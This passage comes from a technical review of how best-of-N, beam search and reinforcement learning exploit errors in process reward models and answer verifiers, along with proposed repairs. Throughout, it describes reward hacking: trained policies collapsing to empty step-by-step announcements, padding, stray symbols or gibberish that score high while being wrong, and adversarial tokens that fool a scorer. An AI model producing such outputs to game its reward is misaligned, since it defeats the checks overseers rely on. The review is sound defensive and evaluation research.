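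Cinquin and colleagues also built a search that keeps sampling next steps until the expected improvement in the score falls below a set penalty for further sampling. It reached 70.5% or 71.4%, depending on the penalty. Maximizing the score more thoroughly did not help here either.

Weak guidance is the better explanation for this result, but not the only one. Twenty next steps sampled from one model may include many rewordings of the same idea, which would limit both the benefit and the harm of extra sampling. Gains on some problems could also offset losses on others. Recording the winning steps' scores at 6 and 20 samples, and reading the steps that replaced the earlier winners, would help distinguish these explanations.

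Greedy best-first search scored only 46.0%, mostly because many runs never reached an answer rather than because it selected wrong ones. The method always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, so it can keep returning to early steps instead of finishing a solution. Only 52.7% of its runs reached an answer. If every unfinished run was counted as wrong, about 87% of the finished ones were right, though they were probably the easier problems. On GSM8K, a set of easy problems on which the PRM had trained, it scored 46.3%, while best-of-8 scored 96.4%. A variant meant to favour deeper partial solutions finished 57.1% of its runs and scored 48.1%. The step scores may still be to blame for sending the search back to shallow steps.

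These results all come from one generator and one PRM, as Cinquin and colleagues acknowledge. Eight finished samples and 20 candidates per step are also small numbers compared with the hundreds of samples after which the best-of-N curves declined.

### Beam search that overoptimizes a PRM

Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found clearer signs of exploitation at larger budgets. They tested PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They first trained a PRM on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had released, but even best-of-N could easily exploit it. They guess that the labels transferred badly because they describe solutions written by GPT-4 rather than PaLM 2. They then trained a PRM on PaLM 2's own solutions, sampling 16 per question and 16 continuations from each step.

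In their beam search, the budget N is the number of partial solutions the search considers at each step. With N = 16 and a beam width of 4, the search samples 16 first steps, keeps the best four, samples four next steps from each, and repeats for up to 40 rounds, ending with 16 answers. Beam search and best-of-N both chose the final answer by adding up the PRM's scores for all solutions with the same answer and returning the answer with the largest total.

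Beam search was much better than best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget rose towards 256, and it often fell behind. Snell and colleagues then split the problems into five equal groups by how often PaLM 2 solved them, and compared budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

| Difficulty group | Beam search compared with best-of-N |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (easiest) | Beam search lost accuracy as the budget grew; best-of-N did not |
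| 3 and 4 | Beam search was consistently better |
| 5 (hardest) | Neither made much progress |

Beam search's decline on the easy problems fits exploitation, since best-of-N used the same PRM but optimized less strongly and did not decline. Snell and colleagues suggest that the PRM judges easy problems mostly correctly, so further optimization mainly amplifies its spurious preferences. On harder problems the generator seldom finds the right answer unaided, so even imperfect guidance helps. The final vote may also contribute to the decline. Beam search answers share early steps, so a wrong answer can collect many related votes, whereas best-of-N answers are independent.

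Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search, which rates a step by generating up to three further steps and scoring the result. It generally did worse than the other methods given the same amount of compute. This is partly because, with three extra steps, a fixed compute budget allows only a quarter as many beams. They also attribute the result to stronger search exploiting the PRM more.

The PRM gave high scores to steps that added nothing to the solution. One problem is to find how many "daps" equal 42 "baps", given exchange rates between invented units. The solution reaches the correct answer, 40, in a step that the PRM scores 0.92. The search then repeatedly adds "And we're done!" and similar lines, each with a score near 0.9. In another example, the solution finds the correct sum, 1600, and restates it several times at scores between 0.90 and 0.95. Elsewhere the search produced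 solutions of only one or two steps.

An empty closing line doesn't change the chance of a right answer, so 0.9 may be an accurate estimate of that chance. But nothing in a search for high estimates favors a useful step over an empty one. Some good steps also scored too low. In a correct solution to a geometry problem, a sensible second step, a proposal to use the distance formula, scored 0.01, and the finished solution scored only 0.39. A beam search would have dropped this solution at the second step if enough competing candidates had scored higher.

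Snell and colleagues nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation by picking the better method for each difficulty group, not counting the considerable computation needed to estimate difficulty. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also found that the best search strategy depends heavily on the generator, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem.

### How accurate the scorer must be

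In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) varied the accuracy of the scorer. The language model CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries, or short Python programs to solve GSM8K problems. To simulate a scorer, they computed a score from the correct result and inverted it at random with a fixed probability. They compared tree search with re-ranking, which is best-of-N over complete programs.

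Tree search consistently did worse than re-ranking when the scorer was right at most 80% of the time. When the scorer was right 90% of the time, tree search's accuracy rose sharply and it began to overtake re-ranking. With a perfect scorer, tree search correctly answered 76.2% of questions on Spider, a benchmark of database queries, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking.

Tree search is more vulnerable to random inversions because it scores more programs. If each wrong program has a 20% chance of an inverted score, the chance of at least one inversion is 67% among five wrong programs and 99% among twenty. Chen and colleagues' search also rated a partial program by the highest score among its simulated completions, so one overrated completion was enough to promote it.

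Real scorers probably need to be better than this threshold suggests, because the simulated errors were random and a trained scorer's errors are often systematic. Chen and colleagues also tested language models as scorers, measuring how often a right program outscored a wrong one. The simulation used a different measure, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 90.0% on Spider once it could see the results of running each program. With this scorer, tree search got 66.0% of the Spider questions right and re-ranking got 67.0%. Their tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

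Chen and colleagues examined the 28 Spider questions that re-ranking solved but tree search missed when both used their strongest scorer. In 17, the scorer gave a wrong program a higher score than a right one, and in 11, the search stopped before it found a right one. Once a wrong partial program received a high score, the search rarely explored anything else.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a rule for how many candidates a scorer can support. Suppose one of n candidates is right, its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and every score contains independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The largest error among the n − 1 wrong candidates is roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives the largest useful pool:

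n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

If Δ equals σ, the pool has fewer than three candidates. It has 16 when Δ is 2.33 times σ and 91 when Δ is three times σ, so small gains in scorer quality allow much larger searches.

They then ran beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. At width 4, where the search compares 16 candidates per step, a PRM raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points over a single sample. When they replaced the PRM with the model's own confidence in its text, one model gained nothing and the other two lost 5.4 and 3.9 points.

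The formula doesn't explain those losses, because its noise is independent of quality and can't make selection worse than a random pick. With 16 candidates and Δ = 2.33σ, selection still finds the right one about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. The losses therefore suggest errors that favour worse steps, such as a preference for fluent but empty text. The PRM results are encouraging, but they don't show that beam search beats best-of-N with equal compute, and widths above 4 took too much compute to test.

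### Scoring progress instead of value

The scorers so far estimate the chance of success from a given point. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step score should also measure how much the step changed that chance. For example, a beam might hold two partial solutions with success rates of 60% and 30%. A step from the first lowers its rate to 55%, and a step from the second raises its rate to 50%. A search that ranks by success rate keeps the first, even though the step made it worse. The progress scores, −5 and +20 points, favour the second.

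Setlur and colleagues call a model that predicts this change, or progress, a process advantage verifier (PAV). Their beam search ranks a step by its value plus a multiple of its progress, and chooses the final answer by value alone. A step that adds nothing, such as "And we're done!", would score roughly zero for progress, so its total score would be about the value of the partial solution before it.

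The success rates behind the progress score come from a second solver, the prover, which should be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step doubles the generator's success rate from 10% to 20%. If the prover is the generator with four tries and a perfect judge, its success rate rises from 34% to 59%, so the step scores 25 points. With 32 tries, the rate rises only from 97% to just under 100%, and the step scores about three. When the prover nearly always succeeds, good steps and useless ones therefore get similar scores. In the experiments, a best-of-4 version of the generator worked better as the prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

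Setlur and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma, Google's open models, on the MATH benchmark. Beam search with PAVs was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model, and needed 1.5 to 5 times less computation for the same accuracy. For the middle-sized model, beam search was eight times as efficient with PAVs as with plain values. Its final pool also contained a correct answer more often than a pool of independent samples did, so its advantage came partly from generating better candidates.

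These gains don't contradict the results of Cinquin and colleagues, whose best-of-8 baseline was harder to beat because it used a PRM to pick the winner. Setlur and colleagues gained about 4% for the middle-sized model without tree search, by replacing the outcome model with a PAV in best-of-N. Their generators had also trained on MATH, so the experiments are weak evidence about unfamiliar problems. The results do show that changing the quantity a step score estimates can make beam search useful where plain values waste much of the compute.

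Step-level selection has also worked outside mathematics. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested agents, which are models that act through tools, and used a verifier to choose each action from up to nine candidates. Success rose steadily with the number of candidates, from 48.7% with one to 55.7% with nine on TauBench, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. Nine candidates is still a small search, and success could decline with larger numbers.

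### A test to run before any tree search

A practitioner can check a PRM cheaply before building a search around it.

1. Draw a few dozen complete solutions to each of several hundred problems. Include problems like those in the PRM's training data and problems unlike them.
2. Record the PRM's score after every step, and whether the final answer is right.
3. Within each problem, calculate how often a partial solution that ends correctly outscores one that ends wrongly at the same step. Report this by depth and by problem set, alongside the correlation.
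4. For a sample of partial solutions, generate at least 16 continuations each and use their success rates to estimate the best accuracy any scorer could reach at that depth.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the partial solutions that a small beam search keeps.

Comparing solutions to the same problem matters because a search chooses among candidates for one problem. A score that reflected only how easy the problem was would correlate well with correctness across a benchmark but would not help choose a step. Grouping by distance from the end, as Cinquin and colleagues did, is useful for diagnosis, but during a search only the number of steps already taken is available.

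If early scores are close to chance while final scores are informative, best-of-N is the safer choice. If early scores are weak but the continuations in step 4 show real differences between partial solutions, a better PRM could make tree search worthwhile. If the continuations show no differences, no scorer can help at that depth, and the search should not drop any partial solutions until later steps.

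The fifth step is needed because the other four use only text that the generator writes without search. Beam search keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores, so overrated ones accumulate. If the PRM ranks ordinary samples well but not the ones the beam keeps, the search is already finding the PRM's errors, and a larger search will probably find more.

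## Optimizing directly against a process reward model

Beam search only chooses among steps that an ordinary generator wrote, so it can't test how a process reward model (PRM) scores text that the generator almost never writes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with an imperfect checker, calls a false positive a "hack" and notes that training can change how often a model produces one.

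Accuracy on ordinary samples therefore overstates how reliable a scorer will be under optimization. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot control, makes this point about how often a verifier agrees with the truth on candidates not selected by search. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once the generator became stronger.

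Testers can instead look for the errors deliberately. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) describes three such tests, in order of increasing pressure: editing existing solutions, optimizing added text for a high score, and training a model on the score. The tests were applied to three open PRMs for mathematics, called Skywork-1.5B, Skywork-7B and Qwen-7B here, with the number of parameters in billions.

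### Edits that keep or break the logic

The first test starts from ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which annotators marked the first wrong step. GPT-4o edited these solutions or their questions. Some edits change only the wording, so the reward model's score should stay the same. Others break the match between question and solution or add a false assumption, so the score should fall. The table gives the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

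| Edit | Qwen-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style had little effect on either PRM's scores. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the two models fail to detect different kinds of broken reasoning. In their analysis, Skywork-7B often fails to detect false assumptions, and Qwen-7B fails to detect unrelated questions.

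The evidence is stronger for Skywork-7B. In the paper's plots, an unrelated question typically lowers Skywork-7B's score by about 0.8 and leaves Qwen-7B's unchanged, but the averages in the appendix point the other way. Qwen-7B's score also drops a lot when only the numbers change, which also suggests that it does compare the solution with the question.

Skywork-7B's result also has a milder interpretation. The model estimates the chance of a correct final answer, whereas Qwen-7B is meant to find the first wrong step. A false assumption that the later steps never use is an error, but it doesn't make the final answer wrong.

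### Inputs optimized for a high score

In the second test, the researchers had access to the PRM's weights. They took eight flawed solutions to AIME problems from 2024 and added 100 tokens to them. An optimizer repeatedly adjusted these tokens in the direction that raised the PRM's score. The researchers then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions to 2025 AIME problems. The solutions stayed wrong, so any increase in score is an error.

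| PRM | Score on the 2024 solutions, before → after | Score on the 2025 solutions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.24 → 0.95 | 0.31 → 0.92 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.38 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.66 → 0.44 | 0.29 → 0.25 |

The tokens fooled Skywork-1.5B almost completely, even on problems not used in the optimization. They were mostly ordinary connecting words and formatting, which suggests that the model's scores depend partly on whether text looks like mathematics. The tokens barely affected Skywork-7B. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to its larger size, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence for that.

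Qwen-7B's score fell even though the optimizer was meant to raise it. Harmless filler would probably have left the score near 0.66, so the optimizer seems to have failed, and a better one might do better. The attacks also differed slightly, because the researchers put the tokens after the solution for Skywork and before it for Qwen-7B.

### Why the lowest step score is hard to raise

Qwen-7B gives each step a score, and Tiwari and colleagues took the lowest one as the score of the whole solution. They suggest this rule explains the model's resistance to direct optimization, since tokens that raise one step's score can lower another's. The optimizer also gets a poor signal, because at any moment only the lowest-scoring step affects the solution's score.

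Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove part of this for steps added at the end. If a solution has k steps with average score r, and someone appends m steps with average score u, the mean changes by

m(u − r) / (k + m).

Adding steps raises the mean score whenever the new steps score above the old average, but it can't raise the minimum, because the old lowest score is still included.

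A flawed solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 has a mean of 0.73 and a minimum of 0.2. Adding four filler steps that score 0.95 raises the mean to 0.84 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. The proof covers only added steps, though, and a model in training can rewrite the whole text and leave out every step that might be wrong. If it writes a single harmless sentence that scores 0.99, the minimum is 0.99.

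### Training on the score alone

The third test requires only the PRM's scores. Tiwari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the 2024 AIME problems, with the PRM's score as the only reward. The model, or policy, writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes those that score above their average more likely.

With Skywork-1.5B as the scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen-7B, which had resisted optimized inputs, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had collapsed to a single sentence that announced a step-by-step solution but gave none. The minimum rule scores a response by its lowest-scoring step, so this sentence, which contained no error, scored high.

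To see what Skywork-1.5B had rewarded, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Style thus accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

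In the first test, rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered Skywork-7B's scores by only 0.02. Skywork-1.5B was not included in that test, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that style can affect scores for text shaped by training even when it barely affects scores for ordinary text.

One weakness of this set-up is that AIME problems are very hard for a model this small, so the policy wrote few correct solutions for training to reinforce. Other studies show that the failure also occurs when initial accuracy is high enough to fall substantially. In *ScalePRM* (2025), rewards from two kinds of PRM reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME dropped to near zero. Training with a reward model that scored only outcomes also collapsed, but not until about step 400. Gupta and Joshi report that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's GSM8K accuracy fell from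 71.1% to 31.2% when a PRM's score served as the reward for whole answers.

Some PRMs are harder for policies to exploit than others. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) compared a PRM trained on human step labels with one trained without labels, which learned from the judgments of the language model it was built from. Policies quickly exploited the PRM trained on human labels. They exploited the unsupervised one less often and less severely, and one policy trained against it ended up 4% more accurate than when it trained on checked final answers. Gadetsky and colleagues don't claim to have eliminated exploitation.

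### How training differs from search

Training applies much more pressure, as an idealized calculation shows. Suppose each round of training made the policy's outputs follow the same distribution as best-of-8 winners. Two rounds would then equal best-of-64, and k rounds would equal best-of-8^k. If the original model writes a hack once in a million samples, and that hack outscores everything else, best-of-8 returns it about 8 times in a million. After seven rounds, equivalent to best-of-2,097,152, the policy would write it about 88% of the time.

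Real training changes the policy in smaller steps, and it can reinforce a hack only after the policy has sampled it. But a policy that learns a hack on one problem can apply it to others, whereas best-of-N sampling has to find it again for each problem.

A verifier's ranking errors affect both which sample best-of-N returns and which samples training reinforces. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, and the program works out which facts decided the case. Before any training, the paper measures each verifier's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations.

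One verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant facts. Its selection error was 21%. During training, the policy padded its explanations with extra facts. The verifier's score ended at 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.87.

Another verifier checked only whether the explanation named the right decision, and its selection error was 50%, no better than chance. Best-of-N would gain nothing from it. Training also gained almost nothing, because in 137 of 150 steps all the samples in each group scored the same, which left no signal to learn from. The first verifier caused damage in all ten repeat runs, but the amount varied. The models had about 4 billion parameters and the task was narrow.

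Even if a PRM picks well among 1,000 samples from the original model, it may reward the worst samples from a model trained against it, so a search budget that was safe before training may not be safe afterward. Using the same PRM to choose among the trained model's samples doesn't fix this, because it gives the highest scores to samples that exploit its errors. *No Free Checker* recommends rescoring the trained model's output with a panel of verifiers not used in training. The panel helps only if its members make different errors, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models used as judges amounted to about two independent votes.

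### An archive of failures

Optimizing only for the highest score tends to produce many versions of one trick. Shihab and Afrin wanted a collection of different failures, so they used quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example of each kind. Their archive has 25 cells, one for each combination of five types of edit and five strengths. The types include adding filler that resembles checking the work, stating an unjustified conclusion with confidence, and repeating a wrong answer.

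The search starts with a correct GSM8K solution, edits it to make the final answer wrong, checks that answer against the answer key, and rescores the solution with the PRM. An edit counts as a failure if it makes the answer wrong but raises the score. An edit that beats the strongest one in its cell replaces it, and the search varies the stored edits to produce new ones. It makes 45 attempts per solution.

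The researchers tested Qwen-7B, the same PRM that had resisted the optimized tokens. When they averaged its step scores, the search found 44 failures, the largest of which raised the score by 0.294. When they used the minimum step score instead, the search found one failure. The failures under averaging affected 18 of 107 problems, but the score rose by more than 0.1 in only four of them.

Padding caused the rise. In a control experiment, two kinds of empty padding produced 47 failures, while three kinds of edit that corrupted the solution but added no padding produced none. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the minimum rule gave 19 failures, compared with 41 for the average, and its largest score increase was 0.020, compared with 0.232. The rule therefore limits how far padding can raise the score but doesn't prevent every failure.

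The results also depended on the PRM. One built on Llama 3.1 showed hundreds of increases, none larger than 0.005. A planned test of a Skywork PRM returned only zeros because the researchers' program couldn't read that model's scores. They discarded the zeros, which would have looked like perfect robustness.

Shihab and Afrin show that repairing the failures in 90% of the archive's cells need not reduce the worst-case danger by 90%, since one unrepaired cell can hold the most severe failure. They built an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, scaled so that the worst was 1, and "repaired" every cell that a search had reached.

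| Cells repaired | Worst remaining failure |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

Coverage limits the average severity. Limiting the worst case also requires knowing how far any possible attack can lie from a tested one, and how quickly severity can change over that distance. With rough estimates of both for Qwen-7B, the guaranteed upper bound on severity was 0.48 whether the audit included the 5 worst cells or the 20 worst, which is higher than the severity of any failure the search had found. The bound fell to 0.02 only when the audit included all 25 cells, and even then it covered only the grid, not every way of writing a wrong solution. A search that finds nothing in a cell also doesn't prove that the cell is safe.

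With the same number of attempts, random edits found failures about as well as the archive did, and trying every cell did slightly better. The archive is useful as a record of which kinds of edit have been tried. Fine-tuning the PRM on the archive's failures, a form of adversarial training, cut the number of affected problems from 8 of 54 to between 2 and 4, but the worst remaining failure was still more than half as strong as before.

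### Empty and misleading answers

Some verifiers also see the correct answer and only have to judge whether a response matches it, which should be easier than judging reasoning. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested such verifiers on 471 maths problems with 13 patterns of worthless answers, so any acceptance was an error. The patterns included stray symbols, random characters, and bare claims of correctness.

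| Verifier | Average acceptance | Highest for one pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 23.7% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72B | 12.0% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek distilled model, 1.5B | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Larger models were generally harder to fool, but at 72 billion parameters the version specialized for mathematics was ten times as easy to fool as the general one. Fine-tuning the DeepSeek model made it more accurate on ordinary answers but also easier to fool with worthless ones.

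xVerify outputs a verdict directly, while the others in the table write out an argument first. Huang and colleagues think that the argument gives misleading text more room to act. In one case, the answer was a single bracket, and the verifier reasoned that it must stand for a set containing the correct number.

They then used three of these verifiers to train a policy with 7 billion parameters. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and the verifier graded only those the checker rejected. GPT-4o served as an approximate ground truth.

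With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's judgments after about 450 steps, by which time the policy had written about 3.7 million answers. Most of the hacks were single symbols or long runs of gibberish. With xVerify, the reward and GPT-4o's judgments stayed within 0.004 of each other.

The original DeepSeek model had also accepted many worthless answers, including 24% of the stray symbols, but the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to find it. A failure on fixed patterns is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't mean that training will go wrong.

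### What a pass establishes

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | The scorer ranks the generator's usual output well | Anything that the generator rarely writes |
| Fixed edits or patterns | The scorer handles the listed changes | Changes that nobody listed |
| Archive search | The search found no serious failure within its budget | Other kinds of edit, and stronger examples of the same kinds |
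| Optimized inputs | One optimizer failed, with one length and placement of text | Better optimizers, and solutions written from scratch |
| Reinforcement learning | One policy didn't exploit the scorer in one run | Stronger policies, longer runs and other problems |

A PRM that passes one level of testing may fail another. Qwen-7B withstood optimized inputs but failed under reinforcement learning, while the original DeepSeek verifier failed on fixed patterns but held up under training. Someone who plans to train on a PRM needs the reinforcement learning test most, because it is the only one in which the policy determines the text. Someone who plans only to search with a PRM learns more from the edits and the archive, since a fixed generator may never produce what a trained policy would.

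An attack that fails on all eight solutions in a test could still work on up to 31% of such solutions, at the 95% confidence level. A pass in reinforcement learning is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the policy isn't trained specifically to find the scorer's faults. The strongest test of this kind is to train an opponent solely to beat a fixed system, as researchers have done with Go engines.

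## Changing the selection rule or retraining the verifier

When a search exploits errors in a learned score, developers can change how the search uses the score or change the scorer. A new selection rule is easier to implement because it leaves the scorer unchanged, but the scorer's errors remain. Retraining can remove errors, but it requires examples of the failure and a way to label them. Both repairs change which candidates win, so testing them requires a new search for failures in the repaired system, as the old failures may no longer be the relevant ones.

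### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues reason that a reward model is reliable on text like its training text and unreliable elsewhere. Their remedy, which they call caution, lowers the score of answers that look unfamiliar:

adjusted score = r − λ · ‖P − T‖²

- r is the reward model's score for the answer.
- T is the list of numbers that one of the reward model's inner layers produces when the model reads the question and the answer.
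- P is a prediction of T by a second, small network, the predictor.
- ‖P − T‖² is the squared distance between the prediction and the real numbers.
- λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

The predictor trains on unlabeled answers that the generator writes to ordinary prompts. It learns to predict T well for typical answers, and its error grows as answers become less typical. Suppose one answer has a score of 0.9 and a prediction error of 0.5, and another has a score of 0.7 and an error of 0.1. With λ = 1, the adjusted scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the second answer is selected. Computing the penalty takes about as much computation as computing the score.

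The table gives accuracy at N = 512, with the same generator and reward model as in the earlier best-of-N results.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty also raised peak accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6%, so it did more than stop the decline. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as rising steadily with N, but their figures show a drop of 1.5 points between the peak and N = 512, some of which may be noise. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts, so the gains on the other two benchmarks are on questions unlike those it was trained on.

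The results in the last column, which use the penalty alone, are a problem for the method. The penalty doesn't measure whether an answer is good, yet it nearly matched the combined score on GSM8K and beat it on the other two benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, adding the reward model back halved the accuracy. Without the reward model, the rule returns the most typical answer, much like a majority vote.

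A second GSM8K experiment varied the weight of the penalty from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only). Accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% at weight 0, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% at 1. If the weights form an ordinary average, the penalty counts four times as much as the reward model at the best setting. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the reward model's score little or no weight.

Formatting may explain part of the gain. In one example, the prompt asks for the final number after a special marker. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer that included the marker from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues think the wrong answer looked unfamiliar because it ignored the required format. Discarding badly formatted answers might achieve some of the same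 improvement, but their main comparison includes neither that method nor a majority vote.

The reward model's inner layers contribute something. When Yu and colleagues had the predictor imitate a random network instead, the penalty alone reached only 72.9% at N = 512. Larger predictors had about half the prediction error of the small ones but ended one to four points lower, probably because they also predicted T well for unusual answers.

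Yu and colleagues prove that the rule beats plain best-of-N in a simplified model where the learned score and the ground truth agree on some features of an answer and disagree on others. Plain best-of-N obtains a fixed share of the attainable gain, about 71% if the score's error varies as much as the ground truth does. With the penalty, the shortfall stays bounded as N grows, so the share approaches 100%. But plain best-of-N never gets worse as N grows in this model, so the proof doesn't cover the failure the rule is meant to fix.

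The penalty can't detect a wrong answer that looks ordinary. If the generator takes a particular wrong shortcut in 1% of its samples, the predictor trains on that shortcut too and may learn to score it as familiar. The experiments also hold the generator fixed. A policy trained on the adjusted score could learn to produce answers that are both overrated and easy to predict.

### Tuning how hard to select

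Khalaf and colleagues leave the score unchanged and adjust how strongly the search selects on it. They prove that the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, under two main conditions. First, when selection gets stronger, the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one must rise with its score. Second, the true reward must be bounded. Best-of-N meets the first condition.

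Whether the true reward declines depends on how good the highest-scoring answers are, despite the theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". Let u again be the share of the generator's answers that score below a given one. As N grows, u for the selected answer approaches 1, so the true reward of best-of-N approaches that of the top-scoring answers.

In an invented example, an answer's true reward equals u for the lower 95% of answers and is 0 for the top 5%. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

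N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N+1).

It is 0.45 at N = 1, peaks at 0.62 at N = 4, and falls to 0.52 at N = 10 and 0.07 at N = 50.

HedgeTune, the algorithm Khalaf and colleagues propose, finds this peak from a set of answers with both learned and true scores. It converts the learned scores to percentiles and solves for the setting where the expected true reward stops rising. In the example, it would return N = 4. It can also tune two other selection rules.

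Soft best-of-N draws N answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λs), where s is an answer's score. When λ is 0, every answer is equally likely, and when λ is very large, the rule becomes plain best-of-N. At the best λ, the score's percentile and the true reward have zero covariance among the answers the rule returns, so a higher score no longer tends to mean a better answer.

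Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers, one plus a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring one. It approximates an ideal rule that weights every possible text by the exponential of its score. The ideal rule gets the highest average score for a given KL divergence from the generator's usual output, but nobody can sample from it directly because that requires a sum over all possible texts. For the same average score, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than the ideal rule's. Its one parameter, μ, can take any positive value, whereas the N in best-of-N must be a whole number. Best-of-Poisson doesn't prevent exploitation by itself, and in the experiments its true reward also rose and then fell.

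Khalaf and colleagues first tested these rules on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They set the true reward equal to the learned score except among the top answers, where they made it fall as the score rose. When they did this to the top 5%, a tuned soft best-of-N got about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N for N of about 50 and above. The researchers built this fault into the data, so the result shows that the tuning works but not how common such faults are.

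For a more realistic test, they used a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one. In some runs they added 25% noise to the labels. Where the true reward declined, HedgeTune found the turning point, and soft best-of-N reached about the same peak. Where the learned score always conflicted with the ground truth, the best setting was not to select at all.

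Tuning can stop a search near its peak, but it adds no information about which answers the scorer overrates. Yu and colleagues' penalty did add such information, which raised the peak on GSM8K. They also criticize the KL-based approach for improving little on best-of-N, and suspect that best-of-N already stays close to the generator unless N grows exponentially.

HedgeTune also needs the ground truth for a sample of answers, the same data needed to plot accuracy against N. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary search over settings can find a good operating point. The sample must be large if accuracy peaks at a high N. If accuracy starts to fall at N = 400, the answers that matter are roughly the top 0.25%, and 1,000 labelled answers to a question include two or three of them. Changing the generator changes the percentiles, so the calibration must be repeated.

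### Limiting the distance from the generator

A scorer with a small average error can still be badly wrong about a rare answer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses this fact to prove that best-of-N can fall short of the best possible policy by an amount that grows in proportion to the square root of N.

An answer that the generator writes with probability 3/N appears among N samples at least 95% of the time, but it contributes so little to the scorer's average error that its own error can be large. Suppose N is 300 and the scorer's root-mean-square error is 0.1. The scorer could then overrate an answer that the generator writes once in 100 samples by a full point, if it scored every other answer correctly.

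The same paper proposes a remedy that limits the distance between the answers a search returns and those the generator writes unaided. It measures the distance by the χ² divergence, which gives more weight to large shifts in probability than the KL divergence does. If the scorer's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples is ε, its average error on the returned answers is at most

ε × √(1 + χ²).

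For best-of-N, 1 + χ² equals N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. The bound is therefore about 2ε at N = 8 and 16ε at N = 512. A rule that keeps χ² at or below 3 limits the bound to at most 2ε, no matter how many samples the search draws. The search can enforce this limit by rejection sampling, which accepts each candidate with a probability that depends on its score.

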